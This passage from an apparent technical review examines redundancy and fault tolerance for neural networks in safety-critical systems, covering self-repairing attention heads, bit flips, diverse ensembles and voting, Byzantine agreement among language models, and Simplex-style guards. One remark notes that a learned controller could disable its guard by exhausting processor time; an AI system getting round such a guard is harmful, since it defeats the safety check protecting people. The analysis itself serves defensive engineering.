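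*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of response in an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As the removals continued, the backup heads contributed more, and other heads that had been suppressing the answer suppressed it less. By the tenth removal, almost no suppression remained. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the later heads also reduced the suppression but produced no backup response, which suggests that the two responses have different triggers.

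The difference matters for redundancy because a standby pump can replace the main pump's whole output, whereas releasing a brake helps only until the brake is fully off. A test that removes one or two heads may therefore make the network seem better able to survive the loss of ten than it is.

### The claim that distributed knowledge tolerates damage

The idea that neural networks survive damage is much older than this research. Researchers expected artificial networks to tolerate damage because brains lose neurons without apparent loss of function, and artificial networks also spread what they learn over many units. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (Kulakov, Zwoliński and Reeve, 2015) reviews the early findings, which conflict. One study reported that a Hopfield network, a simple type of associative memory, tolerated losses of up to 40 per cent. Others found that networks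 do not always tolerate the loss of units, and that the outcome depends on the training method and the initial weights.

Part of the disagreement comes from confusing fault tolerance with graceful degradation. Kulakov and colleagues call a system fault-tolerant if it keeps working properly despite a fault, and say it degrades gracefully if its performance declines gradually. A pedestrian detector that loses a little accuracy with each failed neuron degrades gracefully, but it may already be below its required accuracy. They also warn that the effects of several faults do not simply add up, and that performance may hold steady up to a certain point and then drop abruptly.

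Pruning, which means deleting parts of a trained model to make it smaller, gives an idea of how quickly the decline can steepen. *PIP* (2025) reports the perplexity of pruned language models, a measure of how poorly they predict text. Removing 12.5 per cent of the model OPT-1.3B raised its perplexity from 16.9 to 20.4. Removing 20.8 per cent raised it to 38.7, and removing 29.2 per cent raised it to 98.9. The method is designed to keep the critical layers, so random damage of the same extent would probably raise perplexity more.

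El Mhamdi and Guerraoui (2017), in *When Neurons Fail*, replace the general claim with a bound. They start with a network that has one layer of neurons and approximates some target function. Its error is at most ε′ on every input, while the application can accept an error of ε, which is larger. The difference between the two is the network's spare accuracy. A crashed neuron sends nothing, which counts as zero. Since no neuron's output exceeds 1, and the output node multiplies it by a weight of at most *w*, losing one neuron shifts the result by at most *w*. Losing *n* neurons shifts it by at most *nw*, so the total error is no more than ε′ + *nw*. This stays within ε as long as

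*n* ≤ (ε − ε′) / *w*

A network with an error of 0.04 and a largest weight of 0.01 can lose any six neurons if the application accepts an error of 0.1. Adding neurons increases the number it can lose only if they make the network more accurate or allow smaller weights. The bound is tight, meaning that the worst choice of neurons and input can reach it.

The bound becomes harder to satisfy with several layers, because an error in an early layer passes through every later one. Each later layer can multiply the error by up to *KNw*, where *K* is the steepest slope of the neurons' response, *N* is the number of working neurons in that layer and *w* is the largest weight leading into it. With *K* = 0.25, *N* = 1,000 and *w* = 0.1, each layer may multiply the error by 25. Errors often cancel in practice, so the typical damage can be far smaller, but a guarantee has to cover the worst case.

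El Mhamdi and Guerraoui also assume that neurons are physical units that fail independently, which fits special-purpose hardware better than a graphics processor that computes thousands of neurons on the same circuits. The inequality covers any set of *n* failures, whatever their cause, but a shared cause makes it more likely that more than *n* neurons will fail. If neurons can send wrong values instead of going silent, the proof requires a limit on the size of the signal. Without that limit, no network can tolerate even one neuron that sends arbitrary values, because that neuron can send a number large enough to outweigh all the others.

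### One weight or one bit

Computers limit the size of a number, but the limit is too high to help much. In the common 32-bit format for decimals, changing the last bit of 0.5 gives about 0.50000006, a difference no detector would notice, but changing the highest bit of the exponent gives roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, 2025) lists ageing hardware, cosmic radiation and deliberate attacks as causes of such bit flips in language models, and notes that they can corrupt the stored parameters without any visible warning.

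A model can also depend heavily on particular weights. Yu and colleagues used the term "super weights" for individual parameters whose removal severely damages a language model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that they are critical in the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model OLMo, but finds that this is not true of all modern language models. Engineers cannot find these weights by looking for the largest ones, since deleting the largest weights had no effect in the models tested for this. The pattern of unusually strong internal signals is what matters, and it differs between model families.

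So a network may survive the loss of several whole heads and still fail when a single number changes. An average over random faults can hide this, so fault-injection studies vary where faults occur as well as how many there are. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes experiments on GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 with one to eight random faults in 4,000 runs per model, plus separate series for each bit position, type of component and layer. It treats faults that stop the computation separately from those that silently alter its result. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) also considers the stage of processing at which the fault occurs. Engineers can use such tests to decide which weights to store in error-correcting memory, and this use of functional analysis after training does not require knowing what the weights mean.

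### Damaged hardware and wrongly learned functions

Engineers already have good remedies for damage. Karamat's method locates corrupted regions by comparing the outputs and internal values of a suspect model with those of a clean copy. If no clean copy exists, it disturbs parts of the model and infers the location from how performance changes, which is less direct evidence. A voter that compares identical copies on separate processors can also mask the damage. In all these comparisons, the undamaged network substitutes for the missing specification.

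In the bound from *When Neurons Fail*, the term *nw* limits how far the damaged network's output can differ from the intact network's, and engineers can calculate it from the weights alone. The term ε′ is the distance between the intact network and the target function. Nobody has written down that function for a pedestrian detector, so engineers cannot calculate ε′. The bound can therefore show that a damaged detector will behave almost like the intact one, including on images where the intact one misses a man in a wheelchair.

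Self-repair has the same limitation. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the accuracy of undamaged GPT-2 small on the name task at about 80 per cent, lower than the figure from Wang and colleagues, who counted only whether the right name outranked the other one. The backup heads were present whenever the model gave a wrong answer, and also when Wang and colleagues misled it by repeating both names. According to Rushing and Nanda, the primary and backup heads respond to a shared signal. A wrong signal from earlier in the network is therefore likely to affect both, which in a system of redundant channels would be called a common-cause failure.

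Self-repair may make a wrongly learned function harder to remove. Suppose developers discover that a network recognises bears by the snow behind them, and they disable the heads responsible. If other heads can do the same job, the network may go on using the snow. Confirming that the original heads were disabled would not reveal this, so developers would have to retest the network on pictures of bears without snow.

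Interpretability is still one of the few ways to discover that a network depends on snow, or on repeated names, before that dependence causes an accident. So far, it has explained little of what networks do. The 26 heads account for 87 per cent of GPT-2 small's performance on a single sentence pattern. In a preliminary look at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that drove the output did not fit the pattern they had found in the smaller one. Even with a fuller account of what a network does, engineers would still need a hazard analysis to judge which of its functions are faults, because depending on snow may be harmless in a program that sorts holiday photographs but dangerous in one that warns hikers about bears.

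## The view that diverse trained components can cover for one another

Advocates of N-version machine learning assume that every trained component will sometimes be wrong, and they look for components that are wrong on different inputs. They do this without a specification or a full account of what each network has learned. Machida (2019), in *N-version Machine Learning Models for Safety Critical Systems*, treats each model as a black box, so the method works with any learning algorithm. The idea is older than deep learning. Partridge and Yates (1996), in *Engineering Multiversion Neural-Net Systems*, compared three techniques for choosing the members of such a system.

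The argument comes from N-version programming, with differently trained models replacing separately written programs. The University of York's *Mitigating potential deviations* cites the 2003 North American power blackout as a case where backup systems lacked diversity and failed in the same way as the primary ones. The main purpose of redundancy is to mask errors during operation, but some engineers also hope it will reduce the testing a car needs before it goes on the road.

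Machida points out that trained models offer a second kind of redundancy, which programs mostly lack. Giving the same model a second input can help, because its answer depends heavily on small details of the input. For example, a detector may miss a woman in one camera's image and find her in another taken at the same moment from a slightly different angle.

### Machida's two-version model

Let *E*₁ and *E*₂ be the sets of inputs on which models 1 and 2 are wrong, and let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be the shares of all inputs that these sets make up. Machida measures model diversity by the overlap between the two sets:

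α = |*E*₁ ∩ *E*₂| / min(|*E*₁|, |*E*₂|)

When α = 0, the models are never wrong on the same input, and when α = 1, the other model is also wrong on every input that the more accurate model gets wrong. He measures input diversity with β, the probability that a model is wrong on a second input from the same scene when it was wrong on the first. Low values of α and β mean high diversity.

Taking model 1 as the more accurate of the two, he derives the probability of failure for three arrangements:

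- two models, one input: α*f*₁
- one model, two inputs: β*f*₁
- two models, each with its own input: *f*₁ × [βα + (1 − β)(*f*₂ − α*f*₁) / (1 − *f*₁)]

The last formula starts with the probability *f*₁ that model 1 fails on its own image. Given that failure, model 1 would also fail on model 2's image with probability β, and model 2 fails on a share α of such images. Otherwise, model 2 fails only if its image is one on which it alone fails.

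In Machida's numerical example each model is wrong on 20 per cent of inputs. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, a single model has a reliability of 0.80, two models with one input reach 0.90, one model with two inputs reaches 0.92, and two models with two inputs reach 0.945. Complete independence would give 0.96. (The paper also prints a shortened version of the last formula, which drops a factor and gives 0.94.)

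Adding both kinds of diversity is not always best. If the two models never fail on the same image, at least one is right whenever they share an image. With different images, both can fail, which happens 3 per cent of the time with the values above. By these formulas, separate images help only when α is above 0.2.

The model counts a pair as failed only when both members are wrong. If only one is wrong, the system still has to choose between them. For missed pedestrians, a simple rule works: the car brakes when either detector reports a person, though this causes more false alarms. But if one component reads a sign as "Stop" and the other as "No entry", no such rule is available. For such tasks, Machida's figures are an upper limit on what a real pair can achieve.

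### Ways to make the versions differ

Designers have several ways to create diversity, each aimed at a different kind of shared mistake.

| What differs | Shared mistake it targets | What the versions may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Gaps and labelling errors in one dataset | Gaps common to both datasets, such as too few wheelchairs |
| Initial weights | Accidents of a single training run | Data, labels and architecture |
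| Architecture | Weaknesses in how one type of network processes an image | Data and labels |
| Sensors | Conditions that defeat one kind of sensor, such as low sun for a camera | Blocked views and wrong calibration |
| Method | Mistakes typical of one learning algorithm, or of learning in general | The input and the definition of the task |
| Version of the input | Answers that depend on minor details of one image | Everything the network has learned |

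*Method* is the broadest category. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) defines diverse redundancy as using different paradigms or algorithms for the whole path from sensing to actuation. For example, one channel might be a neural network and another a hand-written program that measures distances with lidar, which scans the surroundings with laser light.

Training networks on different data seems the most direct remedy for gaps in the data, but it can leave each network with less data to learn from. Developers usually use all their data to train the best single model they can. If they instead divide a collection with 300 images of wheelchair users among three networks, each network learns from only 100 of those images, and all three may become worse at recognising wheelchair users. Rosales (2023), in *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep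 Learning Ensembles*, mentions a known trade-off between diversity and accuracy.

Even when networks differ in data, architecture and initial weights, a designer cannot assume that their errors are independent. The networks in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) differed in all three, and the correlation between their errors was still close to 0.60.

### Three versions and a majority vote

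Machida's follow-up, *On the Diversity of Machine Learning Models for System Reliability*, uses measured errors instead of assumed ones. He trained three kinds of model on 60,000 images of handwritten digits: a convolutional neural network, a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) and a support vector machine (which draws the widest possible boundary between classes). They made 109, 293 and 296 errors respectively on 10,000 test images.

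At least one model was right on all but 66 of the images. A voter that always chose a correct model when there was one would have cut the errors from 109 to 66. The majority vote raised them to 193. The usual formula, which assumes that the models fail independently, predicts about 15.

Machida's published rates are enough to work out where the extra errors came from. On 20 images the convolutional network was wrong and both other models were right, so the vote corrected it. On 104 images it was right and both others were wrong, so the vote overruled a correct answer. He derives a general condition from this. With model 1 as the best of the three, a majority vote improves on it only if

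|inputs where only model 1 is wrong| > |inputs where models 2 and 3 are wrong and model 1 is right|

Developers can count both sides of the condition on a test set before they build the voter. The condition is especially hard to meet when one model is much better than the others, as it was here. Machida also tried three neural networks with different architectures, which were closer in quality and made 89, 109 and 155 errors. By the same calculation, their vote makes 90 errors, one more than the best network made alone.

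He repeated the experiments with photographs of Belgian traffic signs. The network with the simplest architecture made the most errors overall, 247 out of 2,520, but it recognised all 45 "Stop" signs. The other two networks misread three and four of them, including two that both misread. A majority vote would have misread those two signs because the simplest network would have been outvoted.

Machida concludes that diverse models are mainly useful for detecting errors. If three models give different digits for the same image, at least one must be wrong, and the system can raise an alarm instead of choosing an answer. On the digits, such an alarm would catch at least 43 of the convolutional network's 109 errors, but it would also go off on 330 digits that the network had classified correctly. Whether the alarm is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and it would be a poor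 choice for a car that brakes each time.

These were small models and simple images, so the rates are weak evidence of how a modern detector would perform in traffic. The condition for a useful vote applies to any three models, but only if they use a plain majority vote. Machida mentions another study, in which three networks predicted a car's steering angle and a weighted vote improved reliability in preliminary tests. He thinks the different voting method probably explains the different results.

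### Voting on outputs that differ

A voter can compare labels for digits or signs exactly, but it needs a tolerance to compare positions, distances and boxes. Redundant sensors present the same problem, because their readings differ slightly even when all of them work. Ali AP, Babu and John (2025), in *A Correct by Construction Fault Tolerant Voter for Input Selection*, treat a sensor as healthy if its reading is within δ of the true value. One healthy sensor may read δ too high and another δ too low, so their readings can differ by as much as 2δ. Only a larger difference proves that at least one of them is faulty.

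The rule finds no fault in the three left edges at pixels 409, 412 and 415 if the accepted error δ is 3 pixels in either direction, because the outermost edges differ by exactly 2δ, or 6 pixels. However, the rule can also miss a fault. If the other channels read δ too high, a channel that reads 3δ too high differs from them by only 2δ and passes, so an edge 9 pixels out of place could go undetected. The sensor rule also assumes that the designer knows δ, which fits a slightly misplaced box but not a missing one.

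When the output is one number, the voter can take the median, the middle value of the three. For distances of 20, 21 and 60 metres, the median is 21, while the average is about 34. The median is also safer than the average when there are two correct answers. If two channels steer 15 degrees left around an obstacle and the third steers 15 degrees right, the median is 15 degrees left, which is one of the two plans, whereas the average is 5 degrees left, which may hit the obstacle.

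Lists of boxes take more steps, because the voter has to decide which boxes refer to the same person. Suppose that three detectors process an image of a woman and a child crossing near a bus stop with a poster on it, and report the following left edges and confidence scores:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 409, score 0.77 | 412, score 0.91 | 415, score 0.84 |
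| Child | 440, score 0.62 | no box | 443, score 0.41 |
| Figure on the poster | no box | 620, score 0.88 | no box |

A typical voter first discards boxes with a score below some threshold, say 0.5, which removes detector C's box around the child. It then matches the remaining boxes by their overlap, usually the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The woman's boxes are all 60 pixels wide and equally high. Those from A and C share 54 of the 66 pixels they span, so their overlap is 0.82, well above the common matching threshold of 0.5. The voter then keeps each person that at least two detectors report and takes the median of the edges. It keeps the woman, with her left edge at 412, and drops both the figure on the poster and the child.

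Lowering the score threshold from 0.5 to 0.4 restores the child to the output, because detector C's box then counts as a second vote. The overlap threshold matters as much. At 0.95, none of the woman's boxes match, so each has only one vote and the voter drops her. At 0.2, the voter may treat the woman and the child as one person, because the child's box from detector A has an overlap of 0.26 with the woman's.

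Weighting the votes by confidence does not remove the problem. Averaging the three detectors' scores gives 0.84 for the woman, 0.34 for the child and 0.29 for the poster. A cut-off of 0.5 misses the child, and only a cut-off between 0.29 and 0.34 keeps her and rejects the poster. In the next image that gap will be somewhere else, or there may be none. Weighting also assumes that a score of 0.9 means the same thing from every detector, which separate training does not ensure.

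With only two channels, a disagreement leaves the voter without a majority. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) discusses a test vehicle with one stereo-camera channel and one lidar channel. To resolve disagreements, the vehicle's designers would have to add a third channel or trust one channel more. Trusting one more would make the other a checker and lose some of the benefit of diversity.

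### Declining to answer

A voter can also abstain and leave the decision to another part of the system. In *Safety-Relevant AI-Based System Robustification with Neural Network Ensembles*, Aldomà, Brando and colleagues (2024) arranged three models in a sequence. A network called a meta-classifier estimates how likely the first model is to classify the image correctly. If the estimate exceeds a threshold set above 0.9, the system uses the model's classification. Otherwise the image goes to a second model, trained on the images the first meta-classifier rejected, and then to a third. If every meta-classifier rejects the image, the system hands over to an external decision maker, which might slow the car or switch on a light that points at the sign.

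Aldomà and colleagues tested the sequence on 12,630 images of German road signs. The first model alone was right on 62.5 per cent and wrong on 37.5 per cent. The full sequence was right on 64.1 per cent, wrong on 7.9 per cent and gave no answer on 28.0 per cent. When they forced it to answer every time, it was right on 67.3 per cent, which leaves 32.7 per cent wrong.

Most of the fall in errors therefore came from letting the system abstain. The additional models mainly made it abstain less often, reducing the share of images without an answer from 41.7 per cent after the first model to 28.0 per cent after the third. The first model would have classified about a quarter of the remaining images correctly. Abstention is only useful if the car can do something safe in the meantime, and with this system it would have to do so for more than one image in four.

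### Judging redundancy by meaning

Conventional double and triple redundancy compares outputs bit by bit and treats any mismatch as an error. *Software-Only Semantic Diverse Redundancy for High-Integrity AI-Based Functionalities* proposes comparing meaning instead, because correct outputs from a camera-based detector can vary. Two runs agree if, for example, both report the same object with a confidence above a set threshold. The method also changes the input slightly between runs, perhaps by adding a little random noise, so that the computations differ but the expected meaning doesn't. It runs in software on almost any computer. Barcelona Supercomputing Center's tool *Safexplain DIVRED* implements it for images and video.

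One purpose of diversity is to protect against hardware faults. Car makers prefer to run both copies of a program on a single graphics processor for efficiency, but a fault in that processor may then cause the same error in both. According to *A software-only approach to enable diverse redundancy on Intel GPUs*, functional safety therefore requires some diversity between the two runs. Noise in the input provides this diversity because the processor no longer performs exactly the same calculation twice.

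The proposal also aims to catch the model's own inaccuracies, but Machida's experiments give reason for caution. When he added noise to the images of traffic signs, the network correctly read only 3 of the 130 signs it had misread before. Shifting and rotating the images corrected more errors but introduced many new ones. The network misread the same three "Stop" signs under every change, and the share of "Stop" signs it read correctly in all four versions of the image fell to 29 per cent. A network that has learned too little about an object will usually misread slightly altered pictures of it as well.

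### Sharing a safety requirement between channels

ISO 26262 gives each safety requirement for a car one of four Automotive Safety Integrity Levels (ASILs), from A to D. The level determines how rigorous analysis, design and verification must be, with D the strictest. ASIL decomposition lets two redundant parts share a requirement, so that developers can build each part to a lower level. In an example from the Delegation Risk Framework's *ASIL Decomposition (Automotive)*, a learned component and a rule-based check, each at level B, together satisfy a requirement at level D.

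The standard allows this only if the parts are sufficiently independent. The levels describe rigour as well as failure rates, but failure rates show most easily why independence matters. Two parts that each fail once in 10,000 demands fail together once in 100 million if they are independent. If 1 per cent of their failures have a shared cause, they fail together about once in a million demands, a hundred times as often. Engineers also have to rule out cascading failures, in which one part's failure disturbs the other. Without independence, the manufacturer has done less rigorous work on each part without gaining the protection meant to make up for it.

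In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) say that independence between learned channels would require three or more components that differ either in function, by using different kinds of input, or in design, with different models, training data and development teams. Each component should be able to detect its own faults and stop its output before it interferes with the others. Morikawa and Matsubara know of no method other than decomposition that lowers the level of a requirement once engineers have assigned it, so each channel may still need safeguards at the original level.

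Morikawa and Matsubara also propose treating a wrong output from a learned component like the failure of a hardware part. ISO 26262 requires no safety measures against three or more independent faults at once, and they think simultaneous wrong outputs from three learned components could fall under this rule. The analogy is weak in one important respect, because hardware parts wear out at different times, whereas three detectors have to detect the same difficult pedestrian at the same moment. They make independence a condition, but for learned components it is the part of their argument that most needs evidence.

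Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that deep learning conflicts with safety standards because it is stochastic and depends on its training data. They propose using redundant and diverse neural networks to reconcile deep learning with the standards, and give examples. Several of the same researchers then built the road-sign system that abstains.

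A newer proposal moves the redundancy inside a single large network. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each sensor its own encoder, a network that translates the sensor's data into a shared internal representation. Later parts of the system work from that representation, so they can continue with lidar data if the camera fails. In the paper's analogy, the encoders are independent channels and the mechanism that merges their outputs is the voter.

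The comparison holds for a broken camera, as long as the lidar supplies enough information for the task, but it is less convincing for learned mistakes. In the implementation Kirchner and colleagues describe, the system projects the lidar data onto the camera's image, and one vision network processes the combination. An error in the calibration or in that network affects both sensors. The merging mechanism is learned, so engineers cannot inspect its rule as they could with a majority vote. The paper presents a concept without experiments and leaves the verification of independence to future work.

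### Language models and Byzantine faults

deVadoss and Artzt (2025), in *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, extend the idea to language models and AI agents. A Byzantine fault is the most general kind in distributed computing. The faulty component may do anything, including sending different answers to different partners, by accident or on purpose. deVadoss and Artzt propose running several AI models in parallel and acting only on what they agree about. Their paper is a position paper and reports no experiments.

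The voters described so far were trusted parts that stood outside the channels. In a Byzantine protocol the members can reach a decision by exchanging messages among themselves, which takes more of them. To tolerate *f* faulty members, a system needs *N* members with

*N* ≥ 3*f* + 1

so fewer than a third may be faulty. A decision needs the support of 2*f* + 1 members. With four members, one of which may be faulty, that means three. Any two groups of three out of four have at least two members in common, and at least one of these is sound. Since a sound member supports only one outcome, the system cannot adopt two conflicting ones. With three members and groups of two, the only common member might be the faulty one, which could support both.

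In the protocol that deVadoss and Artzt recommend, one model acts as leader and proposes a decision. The others exchange messages stating which proposal they received, and commit to it once enough of the messages match. If the leader fails, another model takes over. Learned outputs seldom match exactly, so designers can reduce them to a short list of actions such as "brake" and "continue", or have the other models check the leader's proposal instead of producing their own. In a chat assistant, three instances might answer the same question, and the system would discard an answer if it contained something inappropriate that the other two did not.

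This guarantees that the sound members agree with each other, but not that they are right about the world. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a car's five modules classify an object as a plastic bag, the fifth classifies it as a person, and the car drives on. deVadoss and Artzt present this as the correct result, but the car would also drive on if the fifth module were right. They acknowledge that a majority rule can miss a danger that only one specialised module detects.

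A group designed to tolerate up to *f* faulty members, however badly they behave, can still fail if its members share training data, because a single flaw in that data can make all of them faulty at once. A group of four can tolerate one fault. If each member errs once in a hundred inputs and the errors are independent, the group exceeds that limit on about 0.06 per cent of inputs. If one error in ten is common to all four, the figure rises to about 0.15 per cent. Expanding the group to seven, which can tolerate two faults, would lower the figure for independent errors to about 0.003 per cent, but the figure with shared errors only to about 0.10 per cent.

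deVadoss and Artzt state that the guarantee is void in such cases, and that members with the same flawed objective could consistently agree on a bad decision. They recommend different algorithms, training data, hardware and suppliers. Their example of the chat assistant, however, uses instances with only slightly different training or prompting. Seven copies of one language model with seven sets of instructions count as seven members against a broken server. Against something false that the model learned in training, they may count as one. The designers of the Space Shuttle faced the same difficulty with conventional software. Its four main flight computers ran the same program, so the Shuttle carried a fifth computer with independently written software.

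### Removing and restoring a member

Redundant systems lose protection as members fail, so designers also plan how to remove a faulty member and bring it back. The sensor voter of Ali AP and colleagues counts how many cycles in a row a sensor has not been judged healthy. During a short disturbance, the voter can keep the last good value for a limited time. If the sensor stays suspect beyond a set number of cycles, the voter excludes it permanently. deVadoss and Artzt suggest a similar approach for AI models, in which a supervisor would restart a member that often deviates from the others or replace it with a new instance.

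Restarting a model or reloading its weights repairs damage but does not change what the network learned. A detector that misses wheelchair users will still miss them afterward, and only a differently trained replacement might do better.

Frequent deviation is also an unreliable sign of a fault. In the traffic-sign experiment, a supervisor that removed the network with the most errors would have removed the one that recognised every "Stop" sign. The supervisor can easily reverse such a decision for a detector that works on one image at a time, because the detector can rejoin at the next image. An agent with a memory or a long-running plan must first get the current state from the other members. If they all have a wrong interpretation of the task, the restored agent starts with it too.

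## The view that a simpler guard should provide the protection

Many dependability engineers favour unequal redundancy, in which a learned component does the work and a simpler guard checks it and takes over when necessary. Checking a result is often easier than producing it, and preventing harm is often easier than doing a job well, so the guard can be simple enough for engineers to specify and verify in the usual way. The case for safety then depends mainly on the guard, and nobody has to explain how the learned component reaches its answers. When three learned detectors check one another instead, each must be able to do the whole task, and all of them may have learned the same mistake.

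*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the idea with sorting, which has a simple acceptance test. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a faster one. They can still use the fast program if a small verified routine confines it and checks its result. If the check fails or the fast program runs out of time, the slow program takes over, as in a recovery block. The output is always correct, even if a person does the "fast" sorting by hand, because correctness depends only on the verified parts.

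Some uses of language models allow such a complete test, although nobody could write one for the pedestrian detector. If a model writes a program, a conventional verifier can try to prove the program correct. When the proof fails, the verifier can sometimes produce a counterexample. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, suggest returning the counterexample to the model with an instruction to try again.

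### The Simplex architecture

There may be no way to tell whether a particular command from a flight controller is correct. The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, instead checks whether the aircraft could still recover after carrying out the command, which is easier to determine.

A Simplex system has an advanced controller, which performs well but which nobody can verify, and a safe controller, which is simpler and which engineers have verified. A decision module chooses between them. The design works as follows:

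1. Before the system goes into use, engineers work out the recoverable region, the set of states from which the safe controller can keep the system safe from then on.
2. During operation, the advanced controller reads the sensors and proposes a command, usually many times a second.
3. The decision module predicts the state that would follow if the system carried out that command.
4. If the predicted state lies inside the recoverable region, the command goes through, however odd it looks. Otherwise the safe controller takes over.

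The system starts inside the region, and every command that goes through keeps it there. When the advanced controller proposes a command that would take the system outside, the system is still in a state that the safe controller can handle. This argument does not depend on the quality of the advanced controller, so it holds even for a badly trained network.

Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software is complex and gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the 777 should stay within the range of states that the secondary controller can stabilise.

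Engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller or the switching software, and that the simple controller runs on time and works correctly under the faults the designers have assumed. Otherwise, a neural network could disable its guard by using up all the processor's time, even if it never issued a dangerous command.

In the original design, engineers have to trust both the decision module and the safe controller. Mehmood (2021) describes a variant, Black-Box Simplex, that stays safe even if nobody has verified the safe controller. That controller plans a sequence of commands ahead, and the decision module keeps a sequence in reserve. The safety argument then depends on the decision module's checks, which have to establish that the reserve sequence is safe.

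### A drone inside a fence

Bloomfield and Rushby's example of an aircraft confined to a set volume of airspace shows what such a guard has to calculate. Suppose a learned controller flies a survey drone over a square field 400 metres wide, and the drone must never cross the edge. The safe controller brakes at *a* = 3 metres per second squared and then flies the drone back towards the middle.

To stop from a speed *v*, the drone needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). It also travels for a short time *t* before the brakes take effect, and its measured position may be wrong by up to *e*. The guard must therefore take over while the measured distance to the fence is still at least

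*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

Here *v* is the highest speed towards the fence that the drone could reach before braking starts. With *t* = 0.2 seconds and *e* = 5 metres, a drone approaching at 15 metres per second needs 3 + 37.5 + 5 = 45.5 metres. At 5 metres per second it needs about 10 metres.

Engineers could make the guard even simpler by using 45.5 metres at every speed, but that would stop the drone from surveying about 40 per cent of the field. With the formula, the drone can reach all but about 10 per cent if it slows to 5 metres per second near the edge. So a slightly more complicated guard can give the learned component much more freedom.

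In either version, the guard needs only a few constants and the drone's position and speed, which conventional instruments supply.

The constants are assumptions, however, and damage to the aircraft can make them false. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out that a physical failure can change how a system responds, so the original Simplex design no longer works. If a damaged motor halves the drone's braking, the drone needs 75 metres to stop from 15 metres per second, and a guard that takes over at 45.5 metres acts too late. Their extension, RSimplex, adds fault-tolerant control and a monitor for this kind of uncertainty. The guard also protects only against the hazard in its requirement, so a guard that keeps the drone from crossing the fence does not keep it from hitting a person in the middle of the field.

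### Run-time assurance for aircraft

Aviation has a standard for this approach, ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It describes "run-time assurance", in which engineers limit a function's behaviour during flight because they cannot show in advance that its design is sound. They might use it for software whose source code they cannot obtain, or whose behaviour is too complex for the usual certification process. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the standard's first edition, from 2017, to learned components. A learned component may still behave in surprising ways, but the surrounding architecture should prevent any effect on safety.

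*ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, explains the reasoning behind the standard's second edition. In the standard's terms, the drone's learned controller is the "complex function". An input manager checks incoming data for consistency, for example by comparing the satellite position with readings from the drone's motion sensors. A safety monitor compares the distance to the fence with the limit, and when necessary a switch transfers control to a "recovery function", which brakes the drone. The monitor can check the behaviour of the whole aircraft, as it does here, or the output of the learned controller.

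The guard's parts must meet the assurance level that the guarded function would need without the guard. If flying the drone requires the strictest level, the monitor, the switch and the recovery function must all meet that level. The standard therefore requires the same rigour but applies it to parts that engineers know how to assure.

The standard also requires what Nagarajan and colleagues call coverage. In every condition where the learned controller may operate, a monitor must be able to detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If the recovery function cannot stop the drone in winds above a certain strength, engineers must improve it or forbid flights in such winds. The guard's abilities thus set the operational design domain, even if the learned controller could fly well in conditions outside it.

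The designers must also decide when to hand control back to the learned controller. If it resumes as soon as the drone is one metre inside the limit, it may head for the fence again, and the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which engineers call chattering. The recovery function could avoid this by flying the drone, say, 30 metres further in before handing over.

According to ASTM, the current edition of its standard allows developers to upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This is a big advantage for learned components, which developers often retrain. The standard's worked examples include a machine-learning autopilot and a system that prevents an aircraft from hitting the ground.

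A car needs more from its guard than a drone that can stop and hover, because a car that stops in a fast lane may cause an accident. Designers therefore often divide the guard in two, in a pattern known as doer, checker and fallback. The doer is the main system, which plans where the car will go. The checker judges whether each plan is safe. If it rejects a plan, the fallback brings the car to a safe stop, perhaps on the hard shoulder. Each part of the guard can be simpler than a guard that does both jobs, because the checker does not have to drive and the fallback does not have to judge the doer's plans. Both must work, because rejecting an unsafe plan does not protect the car if the fallback cannot bring it to a safe stop.

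### Where the guard gets its picture of the world

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of knowledge that any system acting in the world needs. A local model represents what is currently around the system, such as the positions of other cars and pedestrians. A domain model represents how those things behave, including braking distances and reaction times. Engineers can usually write a guard's domain model themselves, but the local model is harder to provide because in a self-driving car it normally comes from learned perception.

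Several guards for cars apply written rules to planned actions. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the "AI Safety Force Field" are meant to keep a car out of unsafe situations, and REDriver checks its planned path against Chinese traffic law. Such a rule can set the smallest safe gap behind another car. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the car in front can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the car behind can brake at 6 after a delay of half a second. The car in front stops in 25 metres. The car behind travels 10 metres during the delay and about 33 while braking, so the gap must be at least about 18 metres.

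Engineers can verify that a guard applies this rule correctly. But if the guard takes its list of objects from the same perception system as the main controller, it also misses any pedestrian that system misses. It can then apply the rule correctly and still approve a plan to drive through the space the pedestrian occupies.

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight arrangements. In the table below, an "action guard" checks planned actions against a local model built from learned perception, and a "backup guard" is a conventional system with its own conventional sensing.

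| Arrangement | Source of the guard's picture | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Learned perception and learned control, no guard | None | Unassured |
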